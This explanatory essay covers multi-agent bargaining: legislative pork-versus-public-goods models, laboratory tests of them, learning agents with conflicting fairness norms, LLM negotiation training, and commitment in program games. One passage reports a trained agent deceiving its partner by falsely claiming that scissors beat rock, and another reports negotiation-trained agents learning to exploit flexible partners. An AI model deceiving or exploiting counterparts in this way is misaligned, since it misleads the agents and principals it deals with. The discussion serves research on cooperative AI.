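The shared project gets all the money when α is below 1. Its share drops to 57.1% just above 1, climbs to 72.7% just below 2, and then falls to zero. Volden and Wiseman use this uneven pattern to explain why reforms against special-interest spending often fail. Restrictions on lobbying and gifts, for example, might make private projects less attractive to legislators. The shared project gains if this moves a legislature from all-private to mixed spending, but if spending was already mixed, proposers can keep more for themselves.

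The shared project gets more money when members are more patient. At α = 1.5, its share is 33.3% if δ is 0.5, 66.7% if δ is 0.8 and 90.5% if δ is 0.95. With five members instead of three, each has a smaller chance of proposing next and so accepts less, which reduces the shared project's share at δ = 0.8 from 66.7% to 54.5%. But α then has to exceed 3, rather than 2, before the shared project loses all its funding.

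### The corrected boundary

These figures use a corrected boundary between the mixed and all-private cases. The 2007 paper put the boundary at *qn*(*n* − δ*n* + 1 + δ)/(2*n* − δ*n* + δ), which is 1.64 in the three-member example. *Erratum to “Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods”* (Volden and Wiseman, 2008) explains that the error came from comparing what a proposer gets when everyone makes mixed plans with what it gets when everyone makes all-private plans. But an equilibrium requires that no proposer can gain by switching to a different type of plan while the other members behave as before.

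At α = 1.8 the two tests give different results. Suppose all members expect all-private plans. A proposer then has to give one other member 26.7% of the budget, worth 0.48 to that member, and keeps 73.3%, worth 1.32. The proposer would do better by putting 48% of the budget into the shared project. Both other members would get the 0.48 they need to vote yes, and the proposer would get 0.48 from the shared project and 0.936 from the 52% it keeps, or 1.416 in total. All-private plans are therefore not an equilibrium at 1.8, although they would be under the original formula.

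The same check gives the general boundary. If the proposer moves a unit from the shared project to private spending, it loses *q*, and so does each of the (*n* − 1)/2 members whose votes it needs, for a total of *q*(*n* + 1)/2. The unit is worth α when spent privately, so the proposer can compensate those members and still come out ahead only if α is larger than *q*(*n* + 1)/2, which is 2 in the example. The results for α = 1.2 and α = 1.5 hold under either boundary.

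### Amendments and unequal preferences

Proposers in this model are powerful partly because nobody can change their plans. Volden and Wiseman also analyse a version in which another randomly chosen member can either call a vote or propose a rival plan. By accepting the original plan, that member gives up a certain opportunity to propose, rather than a 1/*n* chance. In the mixed case, the shared project's part becomes δα / (*q*(1 − δ) + δα), which no longer contains *n*. At α = 1.5, that part rises from 66.7% to 85.7%.

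A majority that prefers the shared project cannot always secure the whole budget for it. Suppose two of the three members would rather fund the shared project than their own, and the third prefers its private project. The shared project gets the whole budget when one of the two proposes, but the third member keeps 27.3% for itself when it proposes. The other two could outvote it, but rejecting the proposal would lose them a fifth of the budget's value and leave a one-in-three chance of facing the same proposer again.

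### What people did in the laboratory

Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2011), in *Pork Versus Public Goods*, tested the model on 250 students at Ohio State University. Groups of five divided 50 units of laboratory money between a group allocation and allocations to individuals, with *q* = 0.7 and δ = 0.8. In every round, all five members wrote a proposal. The software picked one at random for a vote and showed what each member would earn from it in dollars. The groups changed after each agreement. Most sessions had 12 rounds, and students were paid for one chosen at random.

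The experimenters gave private spending a weight of α and shared spending a weight of 1 − α, so a higher α favors private projects. The mixed case covers values of α from 0.412 to 0.677. The upper limit is the corrected boundary *q*(*n* + 1)/2 converted to this scale. The table compares the predicted part of the budget for the shared project with the averages from the tenth round onwards, when the students had some experience. The last column includes only proposals of the predicted type, which in the mixed case are those that give private money only to the proposer.

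| α | Predicted | All proposals | Proposals of the predicted type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (all shared) | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 0.45 (mixed) | 48.3% | 93.4% | 87.1% |
| 0.55 (mixed) | 58.3% | 85.8% | 84.7% |
| 0.65 (mixed) | 68.0% | 56.9% | 76.2% |
| 0.75 (all private) | 0% | 11.4% | 2.6% |

The model is right about the two ends of the range but wrong about the direction of change in the middle. It predicts that the shared project gets more money there as private projects become more valuable, but the shared project got less. The wording of the paper's abstract suggests an increase, but the data and stated conclusions clearly show a decrease. In two sessions, the same students bargained at both α = 0.45 and α = 0.55. Even excluding those who proposed only shared spending at 0.45, the average share for the shared project fell from 88% at 0.45 to 78% at 0.55, where private projects were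 worth more.

The students' votes explain this. At α = 0.45 the theory predicts a plan worth $20.93 to the proposer and $9.30 to each of the others, but a plan that unequal had almost no chance of passing. In the mixed range, students were less likely to vote for a plan the more it gave the proposer, even when their own payoff was the same. The mixed plans that did pass at 0.45 gave the proposer $19.51 on average and the others $17.04. Funding only the shared project would have given everyone $19.25, so the proposer's gain from a mixed plan that passed averaged 26 cents. Groups rejected 14% of mixed plans but never rejected a plan that funded only the shared project.

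Fréchette and colleagues calculated which mixed plan would have earned a proposer the most, given how people voted. It would have put 88.9%, 83.8% and 67.7% into the shared project at the three values of α. The students proposed 87.1%, 84.7% and 76.2%. Proposers thus came fairly close to the best they could do, and the departures from the theory came mainly from the voters.

Proposers shared more than the theory predicts, but mainly within their own majority. At α = 0.75, funding only the shared project would have produced the largest total, treated everyone equally and almost certainly passed, but only 6% of proposals did this. The most common plan divided private money among a majority of three members, including the proposer, and gave the other two none. Under that plan, the proposer took about 38% of the budget, compared with the 68% that the theory predicts.

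Voters also limit proposers in experiments with only private money. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025), the best offer a proposer could make, given the observed votes, was sometimes worth less than half of the prize to the proposer. In theory, it should be worth more than half.

Christiansen (2015), in *Greasing the Wheels*, tested for the paradox again and found that average spending on the shared project did not change when members cared more about private projects. Some individuals did hold out for more shared spending, as the theory predicts. Another experiment found the opposite of the predicted effect, so Volden and Wiseman's account of failed reforms has little laboratory support.

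### When private money buys a compromise

Private spending can also help a group agree. In *Coalition Formation in a Legislative Voting Game* (Christiansen, Georganas and Kagel, 2013), groups of three chose where to put a bus stop on a line from 0 to 100. Each member started with 600 points. The members wanted the stop at 0, 33 and 100, and lost 1, 3 and 6 points respectively for every unit it was from their preferred spot. A plan needed two votes to pass. In some sessions, a plan also divided 100 points of private money among the members.

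From the seventh round on, groups accepted 63.3% of first proposals without private money and 76.9% with it. The average position of the stop moved from 38.8 to 49.8, and the members' total payoff rose from 1,350 to 1,483. Excluding the 100 points of private money, the group gained 33 points, although the theory had predicted no net gain.

The gain came from differences in how much the members cared about the stop's location. The total is highest with the stop at 100, because the member who wants it there loses the most from distance. This member usually formed a majority with the one at 0, who loses only 1 point per unit of distance and so needed little compensation for each unit. When the member at 100 proposed a plan that passed, the plan put the stop at 88 on average and gave 71 of the 100 private points to the member at 0.

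The result is consistent with Volden and Wiseman because the settings differ. Here, moving the bus stop costs nothing and the private money is additional, so paying a member takes nothing away from the shared project. The members also disagree about the shared project itself, so they have a reason to compensate each other. In Volden and Wiseman's basic model, every unit of private spending comes out of the shared project, and all members want that project funded. In their version with unequal preferences, if most members value private projects very highly, a proposer who wants the shared project has to compensate some of them with private spending to win a majority. They compare this with President Clinton's promises of perks to gain extra votes for the North American Free Trade Agreement.

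Agents A and B from the compute example could face the same need. Suppose B could get a payoff of 150 elsewhere. Putting all 100 units into the shared project would give B only 100, so B would refuse. If B's private project gets a third of the units, B gets 150 and A gets 200, and a deal becomes possible. Christiansen and colleagues caution that in real legislatures, private projects may be worth less than they cost, as with Alaska's "bridge to nowhere". Giving B's project compute that it barely uses would be an equally poor way to win B's agreement.

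### When everyone must agree

Cardona and Rubí-Barceló attribute the proposer's advantage to two causes: the other members are impatient, and the proposer needs only some of their votes. A unanimity rule removes the second cause. The threshold above which the shared project gets nothing then rises from *q*(*n* + 1)/2 to *qn*, the point at which private spending starts to produce the larger total. With three members, δ = 0.8 and α = 2.5, the shared project gets nothing under majority rule and 76.9% of the budget under unanimity.

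At α = 1.5, requiring unanimity makes no difference because all three members already vote for the mixed plan. The proposer still keeps a third of the budget, and only greater patience reduces this amount.

Cardona and Rubí-Barceló also consider a shared project with diminishing returns, where each further unit of spending adds less than the one before. In one example with seven members, the project's value to each member is the square root of what it receives. If α is 5, their formula gives the project 16% of the budget when a plan needs four votes, 25% when it needs five, 36% when it needs six and 49% when it needs all seven. Only the last figure maximises the members' total benefit, because the proposer considers the project's value only to those whose votes it needs.

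As another remedy, they propose settling the amount for the shared project first and dividing the rest afterwards, which works under any voting rule. At the first vote, nobody knows who will do well in the second, so all members want the amount that is best for the group. This relies on the members being alike. If A and B fixed the shared project's units first and expected to split the remainder evenly between their private projects, A would want all 100 units in the shared project, but B would want none, because it would expect 125 from the even split and only 100 from the shared project.

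With two agents, a majority requires both to agree. Suppose a fair coin decides whether A or B proposes in each round, both get 0 if they never agree, and δ is 0.8. When A proposes, it puts all 100 units into the shared project, which gives B 100. If B refuses, it can expect 125 in the next round, which the delay reduces to 100. When B proposes, it puts 66.7 units into the shared project, which gives A 200. If A refuses, it can expect 250 in the next round, which the delay reduces to 200. Proposing is thus worth an extra 100 to A or 50 to B.

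The average of the two proposals is 83.3 units, the same as Nash's deal. If δ rises to 0.95, A proposes 87.5 units and B proposes 79.2. The gap between the proposals shrinks as the agents lose less by waiting. But if only one agent can propose, the right to refuse protects the other very little. As the sole proposer, A would always get its 100 units for the shared project, while B in that role could put almost everything into its private project, because A would get 0 if it refused.

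In these models the proposer knows exactly what the others will accept, so unanimity never causes a breakdown. Real proposers can misjudge what others will veto. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) studies this problem with three language-model representatives, each instructed to maximise its own constituency's payoff. In one game, the proposer's favourite plan benefits two constituencies and harms the third. There are also two compromise plans, one better for the proposer and the other better for the third constituency. Under majority rule the proposer can try to win with its favourite, but under unanimity it needs a plan the third representative will accept, and the two may disagree over which compromise to choose.

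### From legislatures to software agents

An AI agent that drafts the whole allocation has the same opportunity as a legislator to divert shared money if the other agents can only vote yes or no and delay leaves them worse off. The danger is greater if the same coordinating agent drafts every plan, because the others can't expect to propose one later. Giving each principal a turn to propose, or letting the other agents submit amendments, would restore some of their bargaining power.

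Software agents may lose much less from delay. If they can exchange proposals in seconds and δ is 0.99, the shared project gets 98% of the budget in the three-member example with α = 1.5. A time limit can remove this advantage. If the talks have a 20% chance of ending with nothing after each rejected proposal, the agents should behave as if δ were 0.8, however fast they are.

Majority rule is harder to transfer to AI agents. A legislature can impose a decision on the members who voted against it, but a company's agent normally can't commit the company's money just because two other agents outvoted it. The principals would have to agree to majority rule beforehand. Each legislator also has only one seat, but a principal can run many copies of an agent, so a majority protocol would have to give votes and turns to principals instead of agents.

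The least certain part is how software agents will vote. The students in Ohio protected the shared project by rejecting unequal plans, at some cost to themselves. An agent that accepts any plan at least as good as its expected payoff from another round will behave like the legislators in the theory, and a proposer can exploit it in the same way. Developers could instead build agents that reject any plan that includes private spending. In the three-member example with α = 1.5, each principal would then get 1 instead of an expected 0.833. Legislators can't rely on each other to keep a promise to reject such plans, and agents could do so only if they could check that the others would keep it.

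## Learning agents that meet with different norms

Many AI agents learn to bargain by practising against other agents instead of following rules that a developer wrote. The practice partner is often a copy of the agent or comes from the same developer, so the two can settle into habits that strangers don't share. To test how much this matters, Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of small agents on several games, then compared how they played with their training partners (self-play) and with separately trained agents (cross-play). Cooperation usually survived cross-play in games with one cooperative outcome, but it often broke down in bargaining problems, especially when the agents had learned different norms.

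### Two games with competing fair outcomes

The simpler game is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B: Bach | B: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The fairness rules discussed earlier differ on these two agreements. The utilitarian rule selects Bach, the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, and Nash's rule selects a fair coin toss that both agents can see. The agents play this game repeatedly and can react to earlier choices. As in the compute example, the danger is a mismatch rather than defection.

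In the second game, a red and a blue agent move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. The agents can take the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can take the Disagreement coin. The Cooperation coin is thus a small shared project. The contested resource is the agents' time, because an agent that goes after the Disagreement coin isn't available to help take the Cooperation coin.

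The total payoff is highest if both agents always go for the Cooperation coin, but then the same agent keeps getting more. A norm that also counts inequality lets the disadvantaged agent occasionally take a Disagreement coin as compensation, and its partner should not retaliate. A partner that has learned only to maximise the total payoff does not make this exception. It sees the other agent leave the Cooperation coin and gain at its expense, which looks the same as ordinary defection, so it retaliates.

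For comparison, Stastny and colleagues also used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and an older coin game by Lerer and Peysakhovich. In the older coin game, an agent gains 1 point for any coin it picks up and loses 2 whenever the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Agents cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

### Two ways to train the agents

One training method was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary learning agent adjusts its parameters in whatever direction raises its own payoff and treats the other agent as fixed. LOLA takes into account that the other agent is learning too. At each step it changes agent 1's parameters by

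δ∇₁*V*₁ + δη(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂.

Here *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the agents' expected payoffs, ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to each agent's parameters, and δ and η are step sizes. The first term is the ordinary adjustment. The second is an estimate of how agent 1's change will alter what agent 2 learns next, and how that will affect agent 1's payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this leads agents to learn tit-for-tat, cooperating as long as the other side does. The developer doesn't choose a welfare function, so any norm the agents follow emerges during training.

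The other method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, requires the developer to choose a welfare function. Lerer and Peysakhovich designed it in 2017 to maximise the sum of payoffs, and Stastny and colleagues extended it to any welfare function. Training produces a cooperative policy that maximises the chosen function and a separate punishment policy. During play, the agent simulates what its partner would have done under the cooperative policy and compares the resulting rewards with the actual ones. If the partner appears to have defected, the agent switches to punishment for a while. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents punished by playing selfishly, while those in Stastny and colleagues' 2021 study punished by minimising the partner's reward.

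The study trained some tit-for-tat agents to maximize the sum of payoffs and others to maximize an inequality-averse function. This function starts with the same sum and subtracts β times the gap between the two agents' recent rewards. If the gap is measured over a single concert, Bach scores 5 − 3β and Stravinsky scores 4, so Stravinsky is better when β exceeds 1/3. The deal would also change at β = 1/3 in the compute example, where A and B divide 100 units between a shared project and B's private project. The shared project would get all 100 units below that value and 55.6 units, the egalitarian allocation, above it.

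### Results in self-play and cross-play

The experimenters needed a measure of success that did not favour one norm. They scored each pair of agents under every welfare function used in the experiment, on a scale from 0 for complete failure to 1 for the best possible result. A pair's normalised score is the highest of these numbers, which makes the measure generous. Agents that always choose Bach score 1 because they maximise the sum, and agents that always choose Stravinsky score 1 because they maximise the inequality-averse function. Agents that never match score 0.

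In the prisoner's dilemma and the older coin game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly in cross-play if both agents had the same welfare function and sharply if they had different ones. LOLA agents from different training pairs often failed to match in the concert game. Nobody had given them conflicting norms, but some pairs had settled on Bach during training and others on Stravinsky.

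The paper's appendix gives the scores for tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining version of the coin game.

| | Player 2 maximises the sum | Player 2 is inequality-averse |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 maximises the sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| **Player 1 is inequality-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Different norms led to near-total failure in one pairing and did no harm in the other, a difference that the average score of 0.52 would hide. A likely explanation is that player 2 benefits less from the Cooperation coin. If player 2 is inequality-averse, it takes Disagreement coins as compensation, and player 1 punishes it for this. If the norms are swapped, player 2 never seeks compensation, and player 1 would allow it anyway. On this reading, agents clash when each holds the norm that suits its own principal, which is the pairing that would result if principals chose norms in their own interest.

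Some choices in the experiment limit how far these results generalise. Stastny and colleagues discarded runs in which tit-for-tat agents trained to maximise the sum learned to choose Stravinsky instead. LOLA agents in the bargaining coin game mostly learned an egalitarian norm. The experimenters labelled the runs slightly closer to the other norm "utilitarian", but the difference caused little additional failure. The evidence that different norms cause breakdowns therefore comes mainly from agents whose norms the experimenters set by hand. It indicates how much harm a clash can do, but not how often independent developers would produce one.

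### Agents that accept several norms

Tit-for-tat agents with a single norm have two weaknesses. In the concert game, when one agent keeps choosing Stravinsky and the other keeps choosing Bach, neither gains, so neither treats the other as a defector. Punishment is their only way to react, so they repeat the mismatch. In the coin game, they punish partners that do not deserve it.

Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version gives the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one, chosen at random or in order of preference. If its partner's behaviour fits a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its set. It punishes only behaviour it still classifies as defection after this check.

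Suppose A accepts both norms in the concert game and B accepts only the inequality-averse one, which leads B to choose Stravinsky. If A picks between the two norms with equal odds, and picks again after each mismatch, the agents lose one round on average before they match. If both agents accept both norms and pick this way, they also lose one round on average, and are equally likely to end up at either concert.

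In experiments with the concert game, tit-for-tat agents failed to coordinate only when they accepted no welfare function in common. In the coin game, the pairing that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when the inequality-averse player 2 also accepted the other norm. It scored 0.91 when player 1 accepted both norms instead, and the same when both players did. One agent that accepted both norms was therefore enough to prevent most of the damage.

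### What flexibility costs

A flexible agent ends up following whatever norm a rigid partner insists on. In the concert game, a flexible A would accept Stravinsky when paired with a rigid, inequality-averse B and get 2, whereas A would average 3 if both agents were flexible. The next table shows the payoff principals can expect per round from a rigid agent and from a flexible one, leaving out the first few rounds, when the agents may mismatch.

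| | B insists on Stravinsky | B accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on Bach** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each principal does better with a flexible agent if the partner is rigid, and with a rigid agent if the partner is flexible. The principals therefore face another bargaining problem when they choose how flexible to make their agents. Stastny and colleagues describe adding norms to an agent's set as an improvement that leaves neither side worse off, but this is true only if the partner is rigid. If B is flexible, becoming flexible too lowers A's average payoff by 1 per round.

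The same holds in the compute example. If A accepts both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule but B insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, A gets 187.5 instead of 250. If B accepts both but A insists on Nash's rule, B gets 125 instead of 156.25.

An agent could protect itself by drawing its favourite norm more often. But if A draws Bach 90% of the time and B draws Stravinsky 90% of the time, they match in only 18% of rounds and lose an average of 4.6 rounds before the first match instead of one. Neither gains from this, because they are still equally likely to end up at either concert.

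A proof in the paper's appendix shows that better training cannot remove the trade-off. Suppose each norm is an equilibrium, so that no agent gains by departing from it alone, and each agent follows the norm it prefers. A can't get more than it would by conforming to B's norm, since otherwise A would gain by departing from that norm when both agents were following it. The same applies to B. In the concert game, A therefore gets at most 2 and B at most 1, which is less than each would expect from a fair coin flip. To do better, at least one agent has to give way, and its partner can then gain by insisting on its own norm. The proof holds even if the agents can exchange reliable messages.

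The paper states this limit for any two norms that clash, but the argument works only if each agent holds the norm that favours it. An agent can do better than it would under its own norm if its partner follows a more generous one. This may have happened in the pairing that scored 0.92.

Agents can also end up far below the limit. Stastny and colleagues prove that two agents can come to punish each other forever if each answers any departure from its own norm with permanent punishment. Each then gets no more than it could guarantee itself against a partner that minimizes its payoff. Permanent punishment deters defectors, but it leaves no way to recover from a misunderstanding about norms.

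All of this assumes that the agents share a correct model of the game, including each other's rewards. Tit-for-tat agents need this information even after deployment, to calculate what a cooperative partner would have done, but companies whose agents negotiate with each other would often have reasons to hide it. The developer also has to list the acceptable welfare functions in advance, so an agent can't adapt to a norm that isn't on the list.

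### Language models trained on mixed-motive games

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models on games of this kind. They first used ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns to maximise its own reward. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy, even though some had cooperated to a degree at first. LOLA was impractical as a remedy because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. The researchers instead used Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks.

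An advantage is the amount by which an action turned out better than expected. Ordinary training reinforces an agent's action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, *A*₁. Advantage Alignment instead uses *A*₁ + βγ*SA*₂, where *A*₂ is the other agent's advantage, *S* is a sum of the first agent's earlier advantages that gives recent ones more weight, and β and γ are constants set by the developer. Training therefore favours actions that help the other agent when the first agent has recently done well (positive *S*) and actions that hurt the other agent when the first has recently done badly (negative *S*). The first agent can thus learn to reciprocate without a separate punishment policy.

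One of the test games, Trust-and-Split, has ten rounds. In each round two agents divide 10 coins, which are worth 10 each to one agent and 1 each to the other. The agents' hands in rock, paper, scissors decide which of them values the coins more. Each agent sees only its own hand and sends one message before both claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than 10, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. The agents do best over time if they report their hands honestly and let whoever values the coins more take them all. The table shows average payoffs per round for versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The cooperators learned to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards.

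| Pairing | First agent gets | Second agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

These results confirm one part of the 2021 study and extend it to agents that talk. An agent that cooperates unconditionally does very well with similar agents and badly against a greedy partner. Reciprocating protects an agent from greedy partners, but two reciprocating agents lose some value when they meet. Piche's team also trained a new agent to exploit a fixed partner. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model running with low reasoning effort, the new agent learned tricks such as claiming that scissors beat rock. It learned to cooperate with an Advantage Alignment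 agent because no other strategy earned a higher reward.

Advantage Alignment also weakens the objection that agents need to know each other's rewards. It uses both agents' rewards during training, but afterwards each agent relies only on what it can observe. Training is still unreliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down.

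Piche and colleagues' games leave little room for normative disagreement. In Trust-and-Split, each agent can expect to value the coins more in half of the rounds. The plan with the largest total payoff therefore also gives both agents the same expected payoff, so an egalitarian has no reason to object to it. The learned agents also met only partners from the matching training run. The experiment did not test whether an Advantage Alignment agent would punish, as the tit-for-tat agents did, a partner whose principles led it to take a larger share.

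A principal may not want a fair agent. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model in two-party negotiation, using economic results as the reward. In new negotiations, it captured more than twice the surplus that much larger models did, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. It also held up against hostile counterparts and against stronger ones it had not met in training. This makes the downside of flexibility more serious than it was in 2021. Stastny's rigid agents kept to one norm and did not look for weaknesses, whereas an agent trained on its own gains can learn how far a flexible partner will give way.

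Better training methods can't settle which norm agents should follow. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a developer who trains agents on Nash's rule instead of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is choosing an axiom rather than an optimiser. The developer also has to specify the disagreement point, and usually does so implicitly. Two developers could therefore use the same algorithm on the same game and produce agents that clash.

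Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, tried something close to Stastny's suggestion that agents could learn to deliberate about principles. They gave two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model personas with opposing goals, such as minimising costs and maximising quality. The training material comprised 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of personas. The copies had up to seven turns to find a concrete plan that both accepted. Another language model judged whether they had agreed and scored the plan from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", a standard that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Talks without an agreement scored 0.

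The model trained with negotiation became substantially better at resolving conflicts. A version trained on the same standard without negotiation got worse, and tended to give answers that fitted the standard but were abstract or never reached a decision. This suggests that an agent can learn a value well and still handle disagreement badly, as in the 2021 study. The agents didn't know each other's objectives in advance and had to infer them from the conversation, which is more realistic than assuming they know each other's rewards.

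Anantaprayoon and colleagues used copies of one model for both sides during training and gave a single score to the plan they produced together. The personas had conflicting goals but shared one standard for a good compromise. Two companies with different standards would not have this common ground. The scoring could also produce agents that concede too easily, since almost any agreement earns more than none. Because the score reflects the quality of the joint plan and not either side's share of the benefit, a persona that conceded everything could still score highly.

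Training can also make agents consistent without making them compatible with unfamiliar partners. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuned language models tended to converge on one equilibrium in games that require coordination. This solves the coordination problem for a pair that trains together. LOLA pairs in the concert game had also become consistent, but failures began when agents from different pairs met.

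### Cross-play without joint training

Separately built agents can fail to coordinate even when their interests don't conflict. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which one model sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell its partner which. Gemini 3 Pro took the light to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each treated its own reading as the natural one. Some of the cross-play losses in the concert game may also come from arbitrary habits rather than differing principles. This could explain why scores dropped slightly even between agents with the same welfare function.

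Hayler and colleagues improved coordination by giving all the models the same written principles. In the cat-and-dog game, these led the agents to choose a safe option worth 5 instead of risking a signal that could earn 10. Developers could share such a text without sharing their agents or training data. For a bargaining problem, though, the principals would first have to agree which norm to write down.

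Identical agents also have difficulties. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model chose without communicating. They usually did better than they would have at the game's equilibrium, but open-weight models did worse in battle of the sexes (also called Bach or Stravinsky).

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that agents don't always do worse with a different partner than with a copy of themselves. Two language models, given no extra training, bought resources from a common pool for their private projects, and both got nothing if their combined orders exceeded the supply. When the models' goals conflicted most, pairs of different models did at least as well as either model paired with itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together achieved 79.8% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 63.7% for two copies of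 Sonnet and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. The mixed pair did better mainly because it exceeded the supply in 10.6% of rounds, compared with 30.0% for the Sonnet pair and 22.7% for the GPT-5 mini pair. It reached the best joint outcome in 34.4% of rounds, slightly less often than the GPT-5 mini pair.

Two features of this game made agreement easier than in the 2021 study. First, the models could exchange up to five messages each before buying. When Yao and colleagues removed these messages in games between copies of the same model, the joint reward in the high-conflict setting fell from 63.2% of the maximum to 18.0%. Stastny's agents could signal only through their moves, so part of their failure may have come from being unable to exchange messages. Second, the resource game was designed so that the best joint outcome could favour either agent equally. A pair could take turns over four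 rounds, whereas in the concert game no outcome gives B the payoff of 4 that A can get.

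## How binding commitments lead to incompatible demands

Two agents that can verify each other's promises may still fail to agree. Suppose that before they talk, A binds itself to reject any deal that puts fewer than 83.3 units into the shared project, the allocation under Nash's rule. B binds itself to reject any deal that puts fewer than 44.4 units into its private project, the amount the egalitarian rule would leave for that project. Together they demand 127.8 units, but only 100 are available. Neither can back down, so both get 0. A would have received 166.7 by accepting B's demand, and B would have received 125 by accepting A's.

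Learning agents with different norms failed in a similar way, but A and B could fail without believing in any norm, if each expected the other to give way. DiGiovanni's 2026 essay on AI bargaining describes how capable agents could get into this position. The essay is theoretical and concerns future AI systems, which might be able to make credible promises that people cannot.

### Credible commitments and programs that read each other

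A credible commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later behaviour that the other side can verify. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) separates commitments that an agent can make alone from those that need the other party's consent, such as legal contracts. Commitments can be unconditional or conditional on what others do. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces conditional commitments to Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining and Howard's 1971 book on the prisoner's dilemma and other games.

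In the social dilemma where each agent controls 50 units, if A unconditionally commits to fund the shared project, B still does better by going private, which gives it 175 instead of 150. If A commits to fund the project only if B does too, B cooperates because going private would give it 100 instead of 150.

Software agents could make conditional commitments by showing each other their code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes open-source games, in which each player submits a program instead of an action, and each program runs with the other's source code as an input. The players are in a program equilibrium if neither can gain by submitting a different program. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) gives McAfee's classic example of a program that cooperates if the other program's code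 is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both agents submit this program in the dilemma, each gets 150, and an agent that submits anything else against it gets at most 100. Separately written programs would rarely match exactly, so researchers have also designed programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate.

Programs that condition on each other's code can enforce a deal, but the agents still have to choose the same one. Suppose A's program agrees to 83.3 units for the shared project if B's code is identical, and refuses everything otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both agents to submit this program, and also for both to submit a version with 55.6 units. If the agents prefer different versions and each submits its own favorite, the code doesn't match and both get 0.

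According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

### DiGiovanni's model

DiGiovanni starts from program games but drops several of their usual assumptions, including that both sides choose their programs at the same time. The model divides time at *T*, the point when both agents first know which single program the other has committed to.

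Before *T*, an agent can do three things. It can commit by binding itself to a verifiable limit on the program it will use. The commitment may be partial. For example, A could bind itself never to accept fewer than 60 units for the shared project and leave the rest of its program open, or it could hand the remaining decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory. An agent can also open or close an information channel, such as a server both sides trust, through which it learns about the other's commitments. Finally, it can prepare, for example by thinking through more strategies or developing better ways to make and verify commitments.

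An agent may close a communication channel for strategic reasons. Suppose agent A is developing a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it. Meanwhile, agent B might commit to a high demand, but only if it expects this to influence A. A refuses to receive news of B's commitments to try to show B that committing early won't influence it. This is risky because B may do the same.

After *T*, the bargaining phase begins. Each agent credibly reports what it demands or offers, along with its "outside option policy", DiGiovanni's term for what it will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If they lock in incompatible demands, each follows its outside option policy. In the compute example, both then get 0, but the model also allows an agent to start a conflict, which could leave both worse off than if they had never met.

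The programs can respond to each other during this phase. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands the whole resource if it can prove that the other agent's program would eventually accept. Otherwise it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. Programs can also respond to other facts, such as whether third parties are watching or the other side has committed unconditionally. An agent therefore doesn't have to choose between making a rigid demand and surrendering to whoever commits first.

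### Why an agent would commit early

In a simpler version, each agent either binds itself to its original demand without knowing what the other has done, or waits. If only one binds itself, the other accepts its demand. If both wait, they settle halfway between their demands, at 69.4 units for the shared project.

| | B binds itself | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A binds itself** | 0, 0 | 250, 125 |
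| **A waits** | 166.7, 166.7 | 208.3, 145.8 |

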